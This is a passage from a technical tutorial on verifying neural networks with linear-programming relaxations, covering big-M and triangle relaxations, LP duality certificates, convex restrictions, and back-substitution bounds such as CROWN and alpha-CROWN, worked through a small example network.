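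With M = 10, the same steps give z ≤ (s + 10)/2 for each unit and y ≤ x1 + 10, which explains the relaxed maximum of 11 given earlier. The bound on z is the upper edge of the much larger triangle for a unit with bounds −10 and 10. The inputs can only produce s between −2 and 2, where this edge rises from 4 to 6, although the real unit never outputs more than 2. For any M of 2 or more, the relaxed maximum is 1 + M.

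A verifier that has computed z ≤ 2 by interval arithmetic can keep that constraint as well. With M = 10, the relaxed maximum then drops from 11 to 4, which is the interval bound. The maximum is already 4 with M = 3, because both pre-activations are 1 at the input (1, 0) and the upper edges allow z1 = z2 = 2, giving y = 4. In this network, using M = 3 instead of M = 2 therefore loses all of the triangle's improvement over interval arithmetic.

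The relaxed maximum also depends on which constant is loose. If M+ = 2 is exact and M− = 10, the edge becomes z ≤ (s + 10)/6 and the maximum is about 3.67. If M− = 2 is exact and M+ = 10, the edge is z ≤ 5(s + 2)/6 and the maximum is 5, or 4 if the bound z ≤ 2 is kept. The inputs that maximise y have non-negative pre-activations, where a loose M+ raises the edge more than a loose M− does.

Interval arithmetic gives exact constants for a first hidden layer over a box, but its constants for deeper layers are usually loose. De Palma and colleagues construct a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. For one unit in the second hidden layer, whose true maximum is 2, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3 and an LP over the earlier layer gives 2.25. They minimise the network's output, so higher bounds are better. The big-M relaxation with LP-computed constants gives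 −1.2273, while a relaxation with extra constraints meant to tighten it, but with constants from interval arithmetic, gives −1.2857. The difference is small in a network this size, but it shows that loose constants can make a bound worse even when the relaxation has better constraints.

Better constants also help the exact search. MIPplanet, one of the methods Bunel and colleagues tested in 2017, is a big-M encoding whose constants come from the triangle relaxation rather than from interval arithmetic.

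### When the two relaxations are equal

For an undetermined unit, the relaxed big-M encoding and the triangle allow the same pairs (s, z) if both use the same l and u. If the encoding uses a larger M instead, the triangle is strictly smaller. So the common statement that the two relaxations are equivalent does not apply to an encoding with one large M for the whole network.

When the bounds match for every unit, the equality also holds for the whole network. Each δ appears only in its own unit's constraints and not in the objective, so the verifier can eliminate the δs one at a time without changing the LP's maximum. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) therefore call the result an equivalent LP.

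The verifier can still fix a phase after δ is eliminated. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) proves that fixing δ = 0 in the relaxed encoding has the same effect as setting u = 0 in the triangle, and that fixing δ = 1 has the same effect as setting l = 0. The upper edge becomes z ≤ 0 when u = 0 and z ≤ s when l = 0.

The equality is between two LPs, but a MILP solver given the exact encoding does more than solve its LP relaxation. Before the search starts, a step called presolve simplifies the problem. The solver can use the input box to bound s1 and s2 between −2 and 2 and replace M = 10 with 2, which lowers the first relaxed maximum from 11 to 3. It may also set δ to one value and, if that leads to a contradiction, fix δ at the other.

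The solver can then add cutting planes, or cuts, which are inequalities that every solution with 0–1 values satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. In the running example, every run of the network satisfies z2 ≤ 1 − x2, because neither 0 nor x1 − x2 can exceed 1 − x2 inside the box. The LP's solution at (1, 1) has z2 = 1, which violates this inequality, so adding the cut removes that solution.

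Cuts may also contain the δs of several units, even in different layers, and so represent how the units' phases depend on each other. An LP that has eliminated δ cannot include such cuts directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep δ in their verifier so that it can use cuts from a general MILP solver. They report that such a solver can relatively quickly settle some hard cases on which specialised verifiers run out of time, sometimes without splitting on any δ. The solver often cannot finish verifying large networks, but they found that it can still produce useful cuts quickly.

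## Solving the linear program and reading its answer

Once the verifier has valid bounds for every unit, it can write the whole network as one LP. In Wong's notes, this step moves the network from the objective into the constraints. The solver gets a variable for every value in the network and linear constraints that connect them, instead of a complicated function of the input to optimise.

### The LP for a whole network

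The variables are the inputs, the pre-activation s and output z of every hidden unit, and the network's outputs. The constraints are

- the input region, which for a box means two inequalities per input
- one equation for each weighted sum
- z = s for each unit that is always active, and z = 0 for each unit that is always inactive
- the three triangle constraints for each undetermined unit

The objective is to maximise the violation. In the running example, substituting x1 + x2 for s1 and x1 − x2 for s2 leaves four variables and ten inequalities. The solver maximises z1 + z2 subject to

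- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- z1 ≥ 0, z1 ≥ x1 + x2 and z1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2
- z2 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ x1 − x2 and z2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2

The LP grows in proportion to the network. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, 300 ReLUs and five outputs. Even if all 300 units are undetermined, the LP has only 610 variables, 305 equations and 910 inequalities. In the digit classifier with 48,064 ReLUs, an average of 312 units per image were undetermined. Their triangles add only 936 inequalities on average, and the other units contribute equations.

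The nine LPs for a digit classifier have the same constraints and differ only in the objective.

The property can also be added as a constraint. Ehlers does this and checks whether the resulting LP has a solution. For the running example, this means adding y ≥ t for some threshold t. A solution exists exactly when the original LP's maximum is at least t, so comparing that maximum with t gives the same answer.

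### Why the LP's maximum is an upper bound

Take any input in the region, run the real network on it, and write down every s and z. These numbers satisfy all the constraints of the LP:

- The input is in the region by assumption.
- The weighted sums hold because the network computed them.
- The equations for units with a fixed phase hold because the bounds are valid for this input.
- The triangle constraints hold because the triangle contains every pair (s, z) that the unit can produce between l and u.

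The recorded numbers are therefore a feasible solution of the LP, and the objective there equals the real violation at this input. The LP's maximum is at least that large. Since the input was arbitrary, the maximum is at least the largest real violation.

The proof requires only that the bounds are valid and that the constraints allow every input-output pair the unit can produce, so looser relaxations also give upper bounds. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument for a family of relaxations that also covers smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. The paper minimises a safety margin, so its relaxed optimum is a lower bound.

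### Asking whether y can reach a threshold

In the running example, the LP's maximum is 3 and the network's is 2. Three thresholds show how this gap affects what someone can conclude from the solver's answer alone.

| Threshold t | LP with y ≥ t added | Can the network reach t? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | infeasible | no |
| 2.5 | feasible | no |
| 1.5 | feasible | yes, for example at (1, 1) |

The LP has no solution at t = 3.5. Any real run in which y reached 3.5 would be a solution, so this proves that y stays below 3.5.

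At t = 2.5, the solver can return the input (1, 1) with z1 = 2 and z2 = 0.5. This solution is spurious because the real network outputs 2 there, which is its maximum. The property "y stays below 2.5" is therefore true, even though the LP cannot prove it.

At t = 1.5, the property is false, and the LP is again feasible. But the solver may return the input (0, 0) with z1 = z2 = 1, even though the real output for that input is 0. The upper edges allow y to reach x1 + 2, so the LP is feasible for every input with x1 ≥ −0.5, which is three quarters of the square, while the real counterexamples fill only about 14% of it.

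The solver can therefore return "feasible" whether the property is true or false, because the relaxation enlarges the set of points being searched. If the larger set contains no violating point, neither does the original set inside it, but a violating point in the larger set may lie outside the original one.

### What to do with a feasible answer

The first step is to run the returned input through the real network, ignoring the LP's values for the hidden units. If the real output violates the property, the input is a counterexample.

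If it does not, the input can still be the starting point for an attack, which searches for a counterexample using the real network. A common choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the violation and moves the input back into the region whenever a step leaves it.

The simplex algorithm returns corners of the feasible set, so for t = 1.5 it could return the input (−0.5, 1), where the real output is 0.5. Only the first unit is active there, so y = x1 + x2 nearby and the attack increases both inputs. The box keeps x2 at 1, so after two steps of 0.5 the attack reaches (0.5, 1), where y = 1.5. From (0, 0), the same attack could get stuck, because most deep learning libraries set the ReLU's derivative at 0 to 0. Shifting the starting point by a small random amount avoids this.

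If the attack also fails, the verifier has to report "unknown", tighten the relaxation, or split the problem into cases by phase.

Maximising y often gives a better candidate than asking for any solution with y ≥ t. In the running example, the LP reaches its maximum of 3 only at inputs with x1 = 1, and the real network outputs 2 at all of them. So maximising y immediately gives a counterexample to y < 1.5.

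The input the LP returns may not reach the LP's bound when run through the real network, even when the bound is exact. Consider a network that computes max(0, x1) + max(0, −x1), which equals |x1|. For x1 between −1 and 1, the upper edges of the two triangle relaxations are (x1 + 1)/2 and (1 − x1)/2, which always add up to 1. The LP's maximum is therefore 1, which is also the true maximum. But every x1 in this range attains the LP's maximum, including x1 = 0, where the real output is 0. The simplex algorithm would return −1 or 1, while an interior-point solver, which approaches the optimum through the inside of the feasible set, may well stop at 0.

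An "unknown" result still gives a range for the true maximum, which lies between the network's real output at the returned input and the LP's maximum. In the running example, the run at (1, 1) and the LP give a range of 2 to 3. If the two values are equal, the LP's bound is exact.

Some code reports these cases incorrectly. Liu and colleagues publish short teaching versions of many verifiers, and their version of one incomplete method returns "violated" whenever its upper bound on the violation is positive. If the upper bound on y were 3, it would report the property y ≤ 2.5 as violated even when the property is true. They warn in their survey that an incomplete method's "violated" can be wrong, so a user should read it as "unknown" until running the network on an actual input confirms the violation.

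The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Their teaching version of NSVerify returns "holds" for any solver status other than "optimal", so a timeout would appear to prove the property. Only an explicit "infeasible" status counts as a proof, and even that can result from an encoding error. The earlier test for a bad M, which leaves out the property and fixes the input, can also catch errors in the triangle constraints.

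### Certificates: how to check an infeasible answer

Running the network once can confirm a counterexample, but an infeasible LP provides no input to test. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) therefore calls for a separate certificate when the answer is that no counterexample exists. For an LP, the certificate is a list of multipliers, one per constraint.

At t = 3.5, four of the eleven constraints are enough:

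- z1 − x1/2 − x2/2 ≤ 1 (the first unit's upper edge)
- z2 − x1/2 + x2/2 ≤ 1 (the second unit's upper edge)
- x1 ≤ 1 (from the box)
- −z1 − z2 ≤ −3.5 (the condition y ≥ 3.5)

Adding the four constraints cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ −0.5. Any assignment that satisfied all four would also satisfy their sum, so no such assignment exists. The multipliers used in this sum form a Farkas certificate, which is a set of non-negative multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction of the form 0 ≤ (a negative number). Here the multipliers are 1 for these four constraints and 0 for the other seven. They cannot be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

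The first three constraints alone add up to y ≤ 3, which proves the LP's upper bound. Gokavarapu calls this second kind of proof an entailment certificate. In matrix form, the constraints are Av ≤ b, where v is the vector of variables, and the multipliers form a vector λ ≥ 0.

- If λᵀA = cᵀ, then cᵀv ≤ λᵀb for every solution v. This proves a bound on the objective cᵀv.
- If λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0, then there is no solution v.

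A checker needs to verify only the signs, one matrix product and one comparison, regardless of how the solver found λ.

#### The dual LP

Any valid multipliers give a valid upper bound (weak duality), but some give a tighter one. In the running example, the interval bound y ≤ 4 also has a certificate. Its multipliers are 1 for both upper edges and for x1 ≤ 1, and ½ each for x2 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1. The last two constraints cancel on the left but add 1 to the bound on the right.

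Finding the multipliers that give the smallest bound is itself an LP, called the dual. By strong duality, if the original LP has a maximum, the dual's minimum equals it. A feasible point and a certificate can therefore together confirm the maximum. Here, the input (1, 1) with z1 = 2 and z2 = 1 gives an objective value of 3, and the three multipliers prove that no feasible point gives a larger one.

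By the Farkas lemma, a set of linear constraints has either a solution or a Farkas certificate, but not both. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) states the lemma for equations with non-negative variables. At t = 2.5, the spurious solution satisfies the constraints, so no combination of them can prove that y stays below 2.5. More computing time therefore does not help, and the proof needs different constraints.

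It might seem that one could get a better bound by applying multipliers to the exact network instead of the triangle. In the running example, this means dropping the equations s1 = x1 + x2 and s2 = x1 − x2 and charging a price for breaking them. With a price of ½ for each, the quantity to maximise is

max(0, s1) − s1/2 + max(0, s2) − s2/2 + (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2

When the values come from an actual run of the network, the added terms cancel and the expression equals y, so its maximum is a valid upper bound on y. The solver may now choose s1 and s2 freely between −2 and 2. Each max(0, s) − s/2 is then at most 1, and the last two terms add up to x1, which is also at most 1. The bound is again 3. Salman and colleagues prove that, with the same bounds on the pre-activations, the best Lagrange multipliers for the exact ReLU network give the same bound as the triangle LP.

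#### Certificates in practice

Gokavarapu proves that an infeasible system with d variables always has a Farkas certificate that uses at most d + 1 of its inequalities, however many it has. The running example has four variables, so five inequalities are always enough, and the certificate above uses four.

To prove y ≤ 3 by infeasibility, the verifier would have to add y > 3, but LPs do not allow strict inequalities. Adding y ≥ 3 does not work either, because the LP can reach 3 exactly. An entailment certificate avoids the problem by proving y ≤ 3 directly. Alternatively, the verifier can add a slightly stronger violation, such as y ≥ 3.01, but infeasibility then proves only that y stays below 3.01.

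Gokavarapu gives an example of both approaches, and an error in it shows why certificates are worth checking. Two inputs, x1 and x2, lie between 0 and 1, each unit's upper edge simplifies to z ≤ x/4, and the property is z1 + z2 ≤ ½. The entailment certificate is correct. For the stronger violation z1 + z2 ≥ 7/12, the paper prints multipliers of 1 for the two upper edges and the violation, and 0 for x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1. The resulting sum still contains −x1/4 − x2/4, so the paper's own checking algorithm would reject these multipliers. Changing the two zeros to ¼ cancels the remaining terms and leaves the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/12, which proves the paper's claim that this violation is impossible.

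Some verifiers store certificates in a different form. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) writes the constraints as equations together with a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and the certificate needs multipliers only for the equations. In the running example, the upper edges become equations with the help of two extra variables, e1 and e2, that measure how far z1 and z2 lie below them. Adding these equations to y = z1 + z2 gives

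y + e1 + e2 − x1 − 2 = 0

But the bounds y ≥ 3.5, e1 ≥ 0, e2 ≥ 0 and x1 ≤ 1 make the left side at least 0.5. The checker finds this contradiction by substituting these bounds. The paper also shows that the simplex algorithm can build the multipliers as it runs, so the verifier does not have to solve a second problem to get them.

A certificate proves that the listed constraints contradict each other, not that they describe the network correctly. The two upper edges above are valid only if s1 and s2 lie between −2 and 2. Adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 certifies the bound s1 ≤ 2. Deriving the upper edge from the bounds requires a fact about the ReLU that does not follow from any combination of the other linear constraints. *PICID* (2025) records such steps in two parts: multipliers that prove one bound, and a named rule that derives another bound from it. Solvers usually compute multipliers in floating-point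 arithmetic, so a checker has to account for rounding.

### Restricting instead of relaxing

A different LP removes candidates instead of adding them. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) run the network on a reference input, such as a correctly classified image, and record the phase of every ReLU. They then search only among inputs that produce the same phases. As before, fixing every phase leaves a single LP, which is exact for those inputs. They call this a convex restriction and describe it as roughly the opposite of a convex relaxation.

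In the running example, both units are active at the reference input (0.5, 0), so the restricted LP uses y = 2·x1 and covers the inputs with x1 ≥ |x2|. Its maximum is 2, reached for example at (1, 0), which is a real counterexample to y < 1.5. At the reference input (−0.5, 0), both units are inactive, so y is 0 throughout the region. The restricted LP with y ≥ 1.5 is then infeasible, although (1, 0) is still a counterexample.

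| Answer | Relaxed LP | Restricted LP |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | a candidate, which may be spurious | a real counterexample |
| Infeasible | no counterexample exists | no counterexample with these phases |

Solving the restricted LP for every possible phase pattern would be exact, but relaxations are meant to avoid that enumeration. A big-M encoding whose M is too small is also a restriction, though an accidental one.

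Bastani and colleagues reduced the solving time by first solving the LP without the inequalities that hold the phases fixed, then adding the ones the solution violates and solving again until it violates none. On a digit classifier, this took about 1.5 seconds per image, compared with more than two minutes for the full LP. An intermediate solution may not match any real run of the network, but the final one does.

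Even a correct counterexample from the LP may no longer be misclassified once its pixel values are rounded to whole numbers, as an image requires. The images generated for retraining therefore had to make the wrong class win by a score margin of at least 3.

Their experiments also show how much the result of a restricted search depends on the search used. They looked for misclassified images within 20 steps of the original on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. An earlier gradient-based method found one for 1.32% of the test images, and the restricted LP found one for 7.15%. They then retrained the network on the earlier method's counterexamples. After two rounds, that method found counterexamples for 0.99% of the images but the restricted LP still found them for 6.97%, so the network had mostly learned to resist only the earlier search. All these percentages are lower bounds on the true share of vulnerable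 images, and the restricted LP also tries only the class with the second-highest score.

One displayed formula in the paper swaps the outputs of the active and inactive phases, but the condition printed just above it is correct.

### When the objective is the smallest harmful perturbation

In many papers, the goal is to find the smallest harmful perturbation rather than to check an input region of fixed size. This is the smallest r for which some input violates the property while differing from the reference input by at most r in every coordinate. Because this is a minimum, the directions of the bounds reverse. A relaxation adds candidates, which cannot raise the minimum, so it gives a lower bound on the smallest r. A restriction removes candidates and gives an upper bound.

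In the running example with reference input (0.25, 0), where y ≥ 1.5 counts as a violation, the true smallest perturbation that causes a violation is 0.5, which leads to (0.75, 0). Both units are active at both points, so the restricted LP finds (0.75, 0), and its upper bound of 0.5 is exact. From (−0.5, 0), the restricted LP would find no violation and give no upper bound, although the true smallest perturbation is 1, which leads to (0.5, 1).

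The relaxation's result depends on which bounds the triangles use. With l = −2 and u = 2, the LP allows y to be as high as 2.25 at the reference input itself, so the smallest perturbation it finds is 0, which is a valid but useless lower bound.

A better way is to recompute the bounds for each radius. Within r of (0.25, 0), both pre-activations lie between 0.25 − 2r and 0.25 + 2r. Once r exceeds 0.125, both units are undetermined and the LP's maximum is 0.375 + 3r. This is below 1.5 when r is below 0.375, which proves that no perturbation smaller than 0.375 is harmful. Because the triangles change with r, the search requires more than one LP. The verifier can try one radius, recompute the bounds, solve the LP, and then try a larger or smaller radius depending on the result.

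An attack such as PGD gives bounds in the same direction as a restriction, because both search only some of the real inputs. Salman and colleagues compare relaxations with PGD on the size of the smallest harmful perturbation and the share of test inputs that have a counterexample.

| Quantity | Relaxation | Restriction or attack |
|---|---|---|
| Largest violation | upper bound | lower bound |
| Smallest harmful perturbation | lower bound | upper bound |
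| Share of inputs with a counterexample | upper bound | lower bound |

Papers use the word "overapproximation" in two senses, which can cause confusion. Liu and colleagues use it for a set that is too large, as in a relaxation. Bastani and colleagues use it for their estimate of the smallest perturbation, which may be too large because they searched a set that was too small. Only the first kind of overapproximation can prove that a network is robust.

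The same distinction applies to Liu and colleagues' teaching version of the method, which returns "holds" if the nearest counterexample with the reference input's phases lies outside the input box. But an input inside the box with different phases could still violate the property, so the correct answer is "unknown".

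## Cheaper relaxations and what they give up

The triangle LP grows only in proportion to the network, but a verifier often has to solve many such LPs. Every triangle needs bounds l and u. Solving LPs over the earlier layers gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic, but requires two LPs per hidden unit. For the digit classifier with 48,064 ReLUs, that could mean solving 96,128 LPs per image before the verifier reaches the output. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve such LPs exactly for one set of experiments.

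A second obstacle is that LP solvers cannot easily use GPUs, which run neural networks quickly by carrying out many simple operations at once (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, *Fast and Complete*, 2020). The simplex algorithm, for example, moves from one corner of the feasible set to the next, and each move depends on the last. Faster methods avoid the general solver by giving each unit a simpler relaxation.

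### Substituting from the output back to the input

The simpler relaxation bounds each unit's output with one upper line and one lower line. Both lines are z = s for an always-active unit and z = 0 for an always-inactive one. For an undetermined unit, the upper line is the triangle's upper edge, z = u(s − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is z = a·s, with a slope a between 0 and 1. Any such slope is valid because a·s is at most s when s is positive and at most 0 when s is negative.

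With these lines, a verifier can compute an upper bound on the output by back-substitution:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs z, plus a constant.
2. Replace each z by its upper line if its coefficient is positive, and by its lower line if its coefficient is negative.
3. Replace each s by its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
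4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Set each input to the top of its range if its coefficient is positive, and to the bottom if it is negative.

A lower bound needs the same steps with the lines swapped in step 2 and the ends of the ranges swapped in step 5.

For y = z1 + z2 in the running example, both coefficients are positive, so step 2 gives y ≤ (s1 + 2)/2 + (s2 + 2)/2. Step 3 turns the right side into x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The triangle LP gives the same bound but needs a solver. Interval arithmetic gave 4 because it does not let x2 cancel.

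The result is valid because step 2 never lowers the expression for any input in the region, and step 3 only rewrites it. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) prove this layer by layer in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*. They also note that, under mild conditions, back-substitution gives the same bound as an LP solver using the same two lines per unit.

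The procedure also computes l and u for the hidden units. The verifier treats each pre-activation as an output and works through the layers in order, because a layer's lines depend on its bounds. Interval arithmetic could not determine whether the second-layer unit with pre-activation y − 3 is always inactive, but back-substitution gives an upper bound of 3 − 3 = 0, which proves that it is.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a widely used version. Its running time grows as m²n³ for m layers of n units each. Bounding all the units of layer k takes about k products of n-by-n matrices, each requiring about n³ operations, and the verifier does this for every layer. GPUs also compute matrix products efficiently.

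A verifier can save more time by substituting back through only a few layers, or by using interval arithmetic for the hidden units and back-substitution only for the output. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes a general algorithm that covers these choices. At each unit, the algorithm keeps the tighter of the interval bound and the back-substitution bound, so the extra computation never makes a bound worse.

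### How much each relaxation adds

The methods differ mainly in the lower line. Fast-Lin and DeepZ, two verifiers from 2018, use a = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. The inputs then have the same coefficients in the upper and lower bounds, so one backward pass can compute both. With a = ½ in the running example, that pass gives x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2. CROWN and DeepPoly don't require the lines to be parallel and usually give the lower line a slope of 0 or 1.

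Reluplex and its successor Marabou use a basic relaxation that keeps both lower sides of the triangle but replaces the slanted upper edge with z ≤ u. The loosest set in common use is the box from interval arithmetic, 0 ≤ z ≤ u. The table compares the areas of these sets for s between l and u, and the bounds they give on y, whose true range is 0 to 2.

| Relaxation | Area | Area for l = −2, u = 2 | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
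|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | −lu/2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Two parallel lines | −lu | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Upper edge and z ≥ 0 | u(u − l)/2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Upper edge and z ≥ s | −l(u − l)/2 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z ≤ u | u(u − 2l)/2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Box | u(u − l) | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The first four relaxations share an upper edge, so they give the same upper bound. Their lower bounds differ because of the slope. If both units use slope a, back-substitution gives

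y ≥ a·s1 + a·s2 = 2a·x1 ≥ −2a

The lower bound is therefore 0 for slope 0, −1 for the parallel lines and −2 for slope 1, although all three sets have area 4. The box has area 8, but its lower bound of 0 is exact.

### Choosing the slope by area

CROWN picks the slope that leaves the smallest area between the two lines. At s = l, the upper edge is at 0 and the lower line at a·l, so the gap between them is −a·l. At s = u, the gap is u − a·u. It changes linearly in between, so the area is the width u − l times the average of the two gaps:

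area = (u − l)(u − a(u + l))/2

The area is linear in a, so it is smallest at a = 0 or a = 1. If u is larger than −l, the area shrinks as a grows, and slope 1 is best. If u is smaller than −l, slope 0 is best. For a unit with l = −1 and u = 9, slope 1 leaves an area of 5, only slightly more than the triangle's 4.5, while the parallel lines leave 9 and slope 0 leaves 45.

When u = −l, every slope gives the same area. Zhang and colleagues use slope 1 in that case, which gives the loosest lower bound on y.

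The area rule can also give a worse bound when the two areas differ. Add a bias of 0.5 to both pre-activations in the running example, so that s1 and s2 lie between −1.5 and 2.5. The area per unit is now 3 with slope 1 and 5 with slope 0, so the area rule gives slope 1. The bound is then y ≥ s1 + s2 = 2·x1 + 1 ≥ −1, whereas slope 0 gives the exact minimum, 0.

Choosing slopes by area works poorly here because area weights every value of s equally, while the final bound depends on the input where the substituted expression is lowest. That input has x1 = −1, where both pre-activations can be negative and slope 1 is least accurate. The area rule also sets each unit's slope separately, although step 3 adds the lines of different units. For max(0, x1) + max(0, −x1) with x1 between −1 and 1, slopes a1 and a2 give a lower bound of −|a1 − a2|. This bound is exact when the slopes are equal, so the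 best slope for one unit depends on the slope of the other.

Even so, the rule works better than parallel lines on many networks. Zhang and colleagues compared the largest perturbation radius that CROWN and Fast-Lin could certify when every pixel may change by up to that radius. On a four-layer digit classifier with 1,024 units per layer, CROWN's radius was 21% larger on average. On a seven-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was 26% larger. On a single CPU core, CROWN took 17 seconds per image on the second network and Fast-Lin took 9. CROWN's separate passes for the upper and lower bounds probably account for much of the extra time.

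### The slope as a dual multiplier

In 2018, Wong and Kolter derived a method very similar to Fast-Lin from the dual of the triangle LP. It uses a feasible dual point, which is any set of multipliers that meets the dual's constraints and therefore gives a valid bound.

For a lower bound, the slope a determines how the multipliers are shared between the triangle's two lower sides. Multiplying z ≥ s by a and z ≥ 0 by 1 − a, then adding them, gives

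z ≥ a·s

For the parallel lines in the running example, both multipliers are ½. Adding the four resulting inequalities gives y ≥ x1, and adding the box constraint x1 ≥ −1 gives a certificate for y ≥ −1. With slope 0, the certificate uses only z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, and it proves y ≥ 0. No multipliers can prove a larger lower bound, because 0 is the LP's minimum.

Wong and Kolter's method computes a feasible point of the dual LP in one backward pass, so it does not have to solve the LP. The pass starts from the coefficients of the objective. At each weighted sum, it multiplies the coefficients by the transposed weight matrix. At each undetermined unit, it multiplies the coefficient by the slope of the upper or lower line, depending on the coefficient's sign. Back-substitution computes the same coefficients.

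A feasible dual point immediately gives a valid bound, while a simplex solver working on the original LP gives one only when it finishes. If the solver is maximising a violation and stops early, it has a feasible point, but the LP's maximum may be higher than the objective value at that point.

### Optimising the slopes

Any lower slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for slopes that give a tighter one. Xu and colleagues do this with a method now called α-CROWN, where α stands for the lower slopes. It computes the bound by back-substitution, then tightens it by projected gradient descent on the slopes, which keeps them between 0 and 1.

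The best slope may lie strictly between 0 and 1. Consider a network that returns max(0, x1) − ½·max(0, x1 + 1) for x1 between −1 and 1. The second unit is always active, so the output equals max(0, x1) − x1/2 − ½. Its minimum is −½, at x1 = 0. With slope a for the first unit, back-substitution gives

output ≥ (a − ½)·x1 − ½ ≥ −|a − ½| − ½

Slopes 0 and 1 both give a bound of −1, while slope ½ gives the exact minimum, −½. Starting from slope 1, a gradient step of 0.25 changes the slope to 0.75 and improves the bound to −0.75. A second step reaches slope ½. The verifier could have stopped after either step with a valid bound.

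One displayed formula in the paper by Xu and colleagues minimises the lower bound over the slopes, which would pick the loosest bound. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) correctly maximise the bound in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*.

α-CROWN cannot improve the upper bound of 3 on y in the running example. Both coefficients are positive, so back-substitution uses only the upper edges, and the lower slopes do not appear.

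#### When the result equals the triangle LP's

When α-CROWN and the triangle LP use the same l and u for each hidden unit, the best slopes give α-CROWN the same bound as the LP, because choosing the slopes amounts to choosing the LP's dual multipliers. With l and u fixed, neither α-CROWN nor any other two-line method here can give a tighter bound than the LP. Gradient descent may not find the best slopes.

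The equality can fail when l and u contain information that the earlier layers' relaxation does not. In the LP, the triangle constraints keep s between l and u. Back-substitution uses l and u to construct the lines but does not otherwise enforce them. Suppose a verifier fixes both units in the running example as active and minimizes y. The LP includes s1 ≥ 0 and s2 ≥ 0, so its minimum is 0. Back-substitution uses only y = 2·x1 and returns −2. A later method, β-CROWN, adds multipliers for these phase constraints.

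#### When it beats an LP with fixed bounds

An LP solver needs fixed numbers for l and u, because making them variables would put products and quotients of variables into the upper edge, and the problem would no longer be linear. In α-CROWN, the bounds on deeper hidden units come from back-substitution and depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so changing those slopes can tighten the relaxation itself.

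For example, add a second hidden layer to the running example, with pre-activations s3 = y + 0.5 and s4 = y + 3, and let the network return w = z3 − z4. Since y is never negative, both units are always active and w is −2.5 for every input. Suppose the verifier starts with slope 1 for the first layer, as the area rule recommends:

1. Back-substitution gives −2 ≤ y ≤ 3, so s3 lies between −1.5 and 3.5 and its unit looks undetermined. The bounds on s4 are 1 and 6, so the verifier knows that z4 = y + 3.
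2. The upper edge for the third unit is z3 ≤ 0.7(s3 + 1.5) = 0.7y + 1.4, which gives w ≤ −0.3y − 1.6.
3. With slope 1, the lower bound on y is −2, so back-substitution gives w ≤ −1. A triangle LP with the same l and u knows that y ≥ 0 and gives w ≤ −1.6.
4. Lowering both first-layer slopes to 0 raises the lower bound on s3 to 0.5. The third unit is now always active, and the bound becomes w ≤ −2.5, which is exact.

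Rebuilding the LP with the new bounds would also give −2.5, so α-CROWN's advantage is only over an LP with fixed bounds. Xu and colleagues show the same pattern on a trained network. The LP's bound was much tighter than back-substitution's at first, but optimising the slopes soon gave a tighter bound than the LP's. A new LP with the optimised l and u then gave a slightly tighter bound still.

They estimate that optimising the slopes is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving an LP. They used the resulting bounds in a complete verifier that splits the problem into cases, and compared it with an LP-based verifier that chooses its splits by a similar rule. On the easiest CIFAR-10 problems, the LP-based verifier took 523 seconds on average and examined 585 cases, while theirs took 12 seconds and examined 2,589. That is about 0.9 seconds per case for the LP-based verifier and 0.005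 for theirs. Both had one CPU and one GPU, and their verifier processed hundreds of cases at once on the GPU. On a deeper network, their verifier averaged 82 seconds. The LP-based verifier averaged 2,855 seconds and ran out of time on 54% of the problems.

### Relaxation designs of 2026

Much of the recent work extends optimised slopes to activation functions other than ReLU. SLiR, a method by Kern and colleagues, lets the verifier choose any slope m for the upper line of an activation function f. The verifier then computes the line as m·s + b, where b is the largest value of f(s) − m·s for s between l and u. The line is valid by construction, so the verifier does not have to prove validity again when the slope changes. A lower line uses the smallest value instead.

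For a ReLU with l = −2 and u = 2, the formula gives z ≤ 2 for slope 0, z ≤ s/2 + 1 for slope ½ and z ≤ s + 2 for slope 1. The second is the triangle's upper edge, and it is never above the other two lines between l and u. Kern and colleagues prove that a verifier only needs to consider slopes that occur on the boundary of the convex hull. The hull of a ReLU has a single upper edge, so α-CROWN optimises only the lower slopes.

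For activation functions other than ReLU, both slopes can matter. On a digit classifier with Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU, SLiR verified 76 of 100 images and α-CROWN verified 47. SLiR took 5,860 seconds in total, while α-CROWN took 3,959.

In the same experiments, α-CROWN's initial lines verified 27 of 100 images on a six-layer digit classifier with sigmoid activations, taking 16 seconds on four CPU cores. Optimising the slopes raised the number to 33 but took 3,185 seconds. Verifiers can therefore save time by trying the initial lines first and optimising only for the images they fail to verify.

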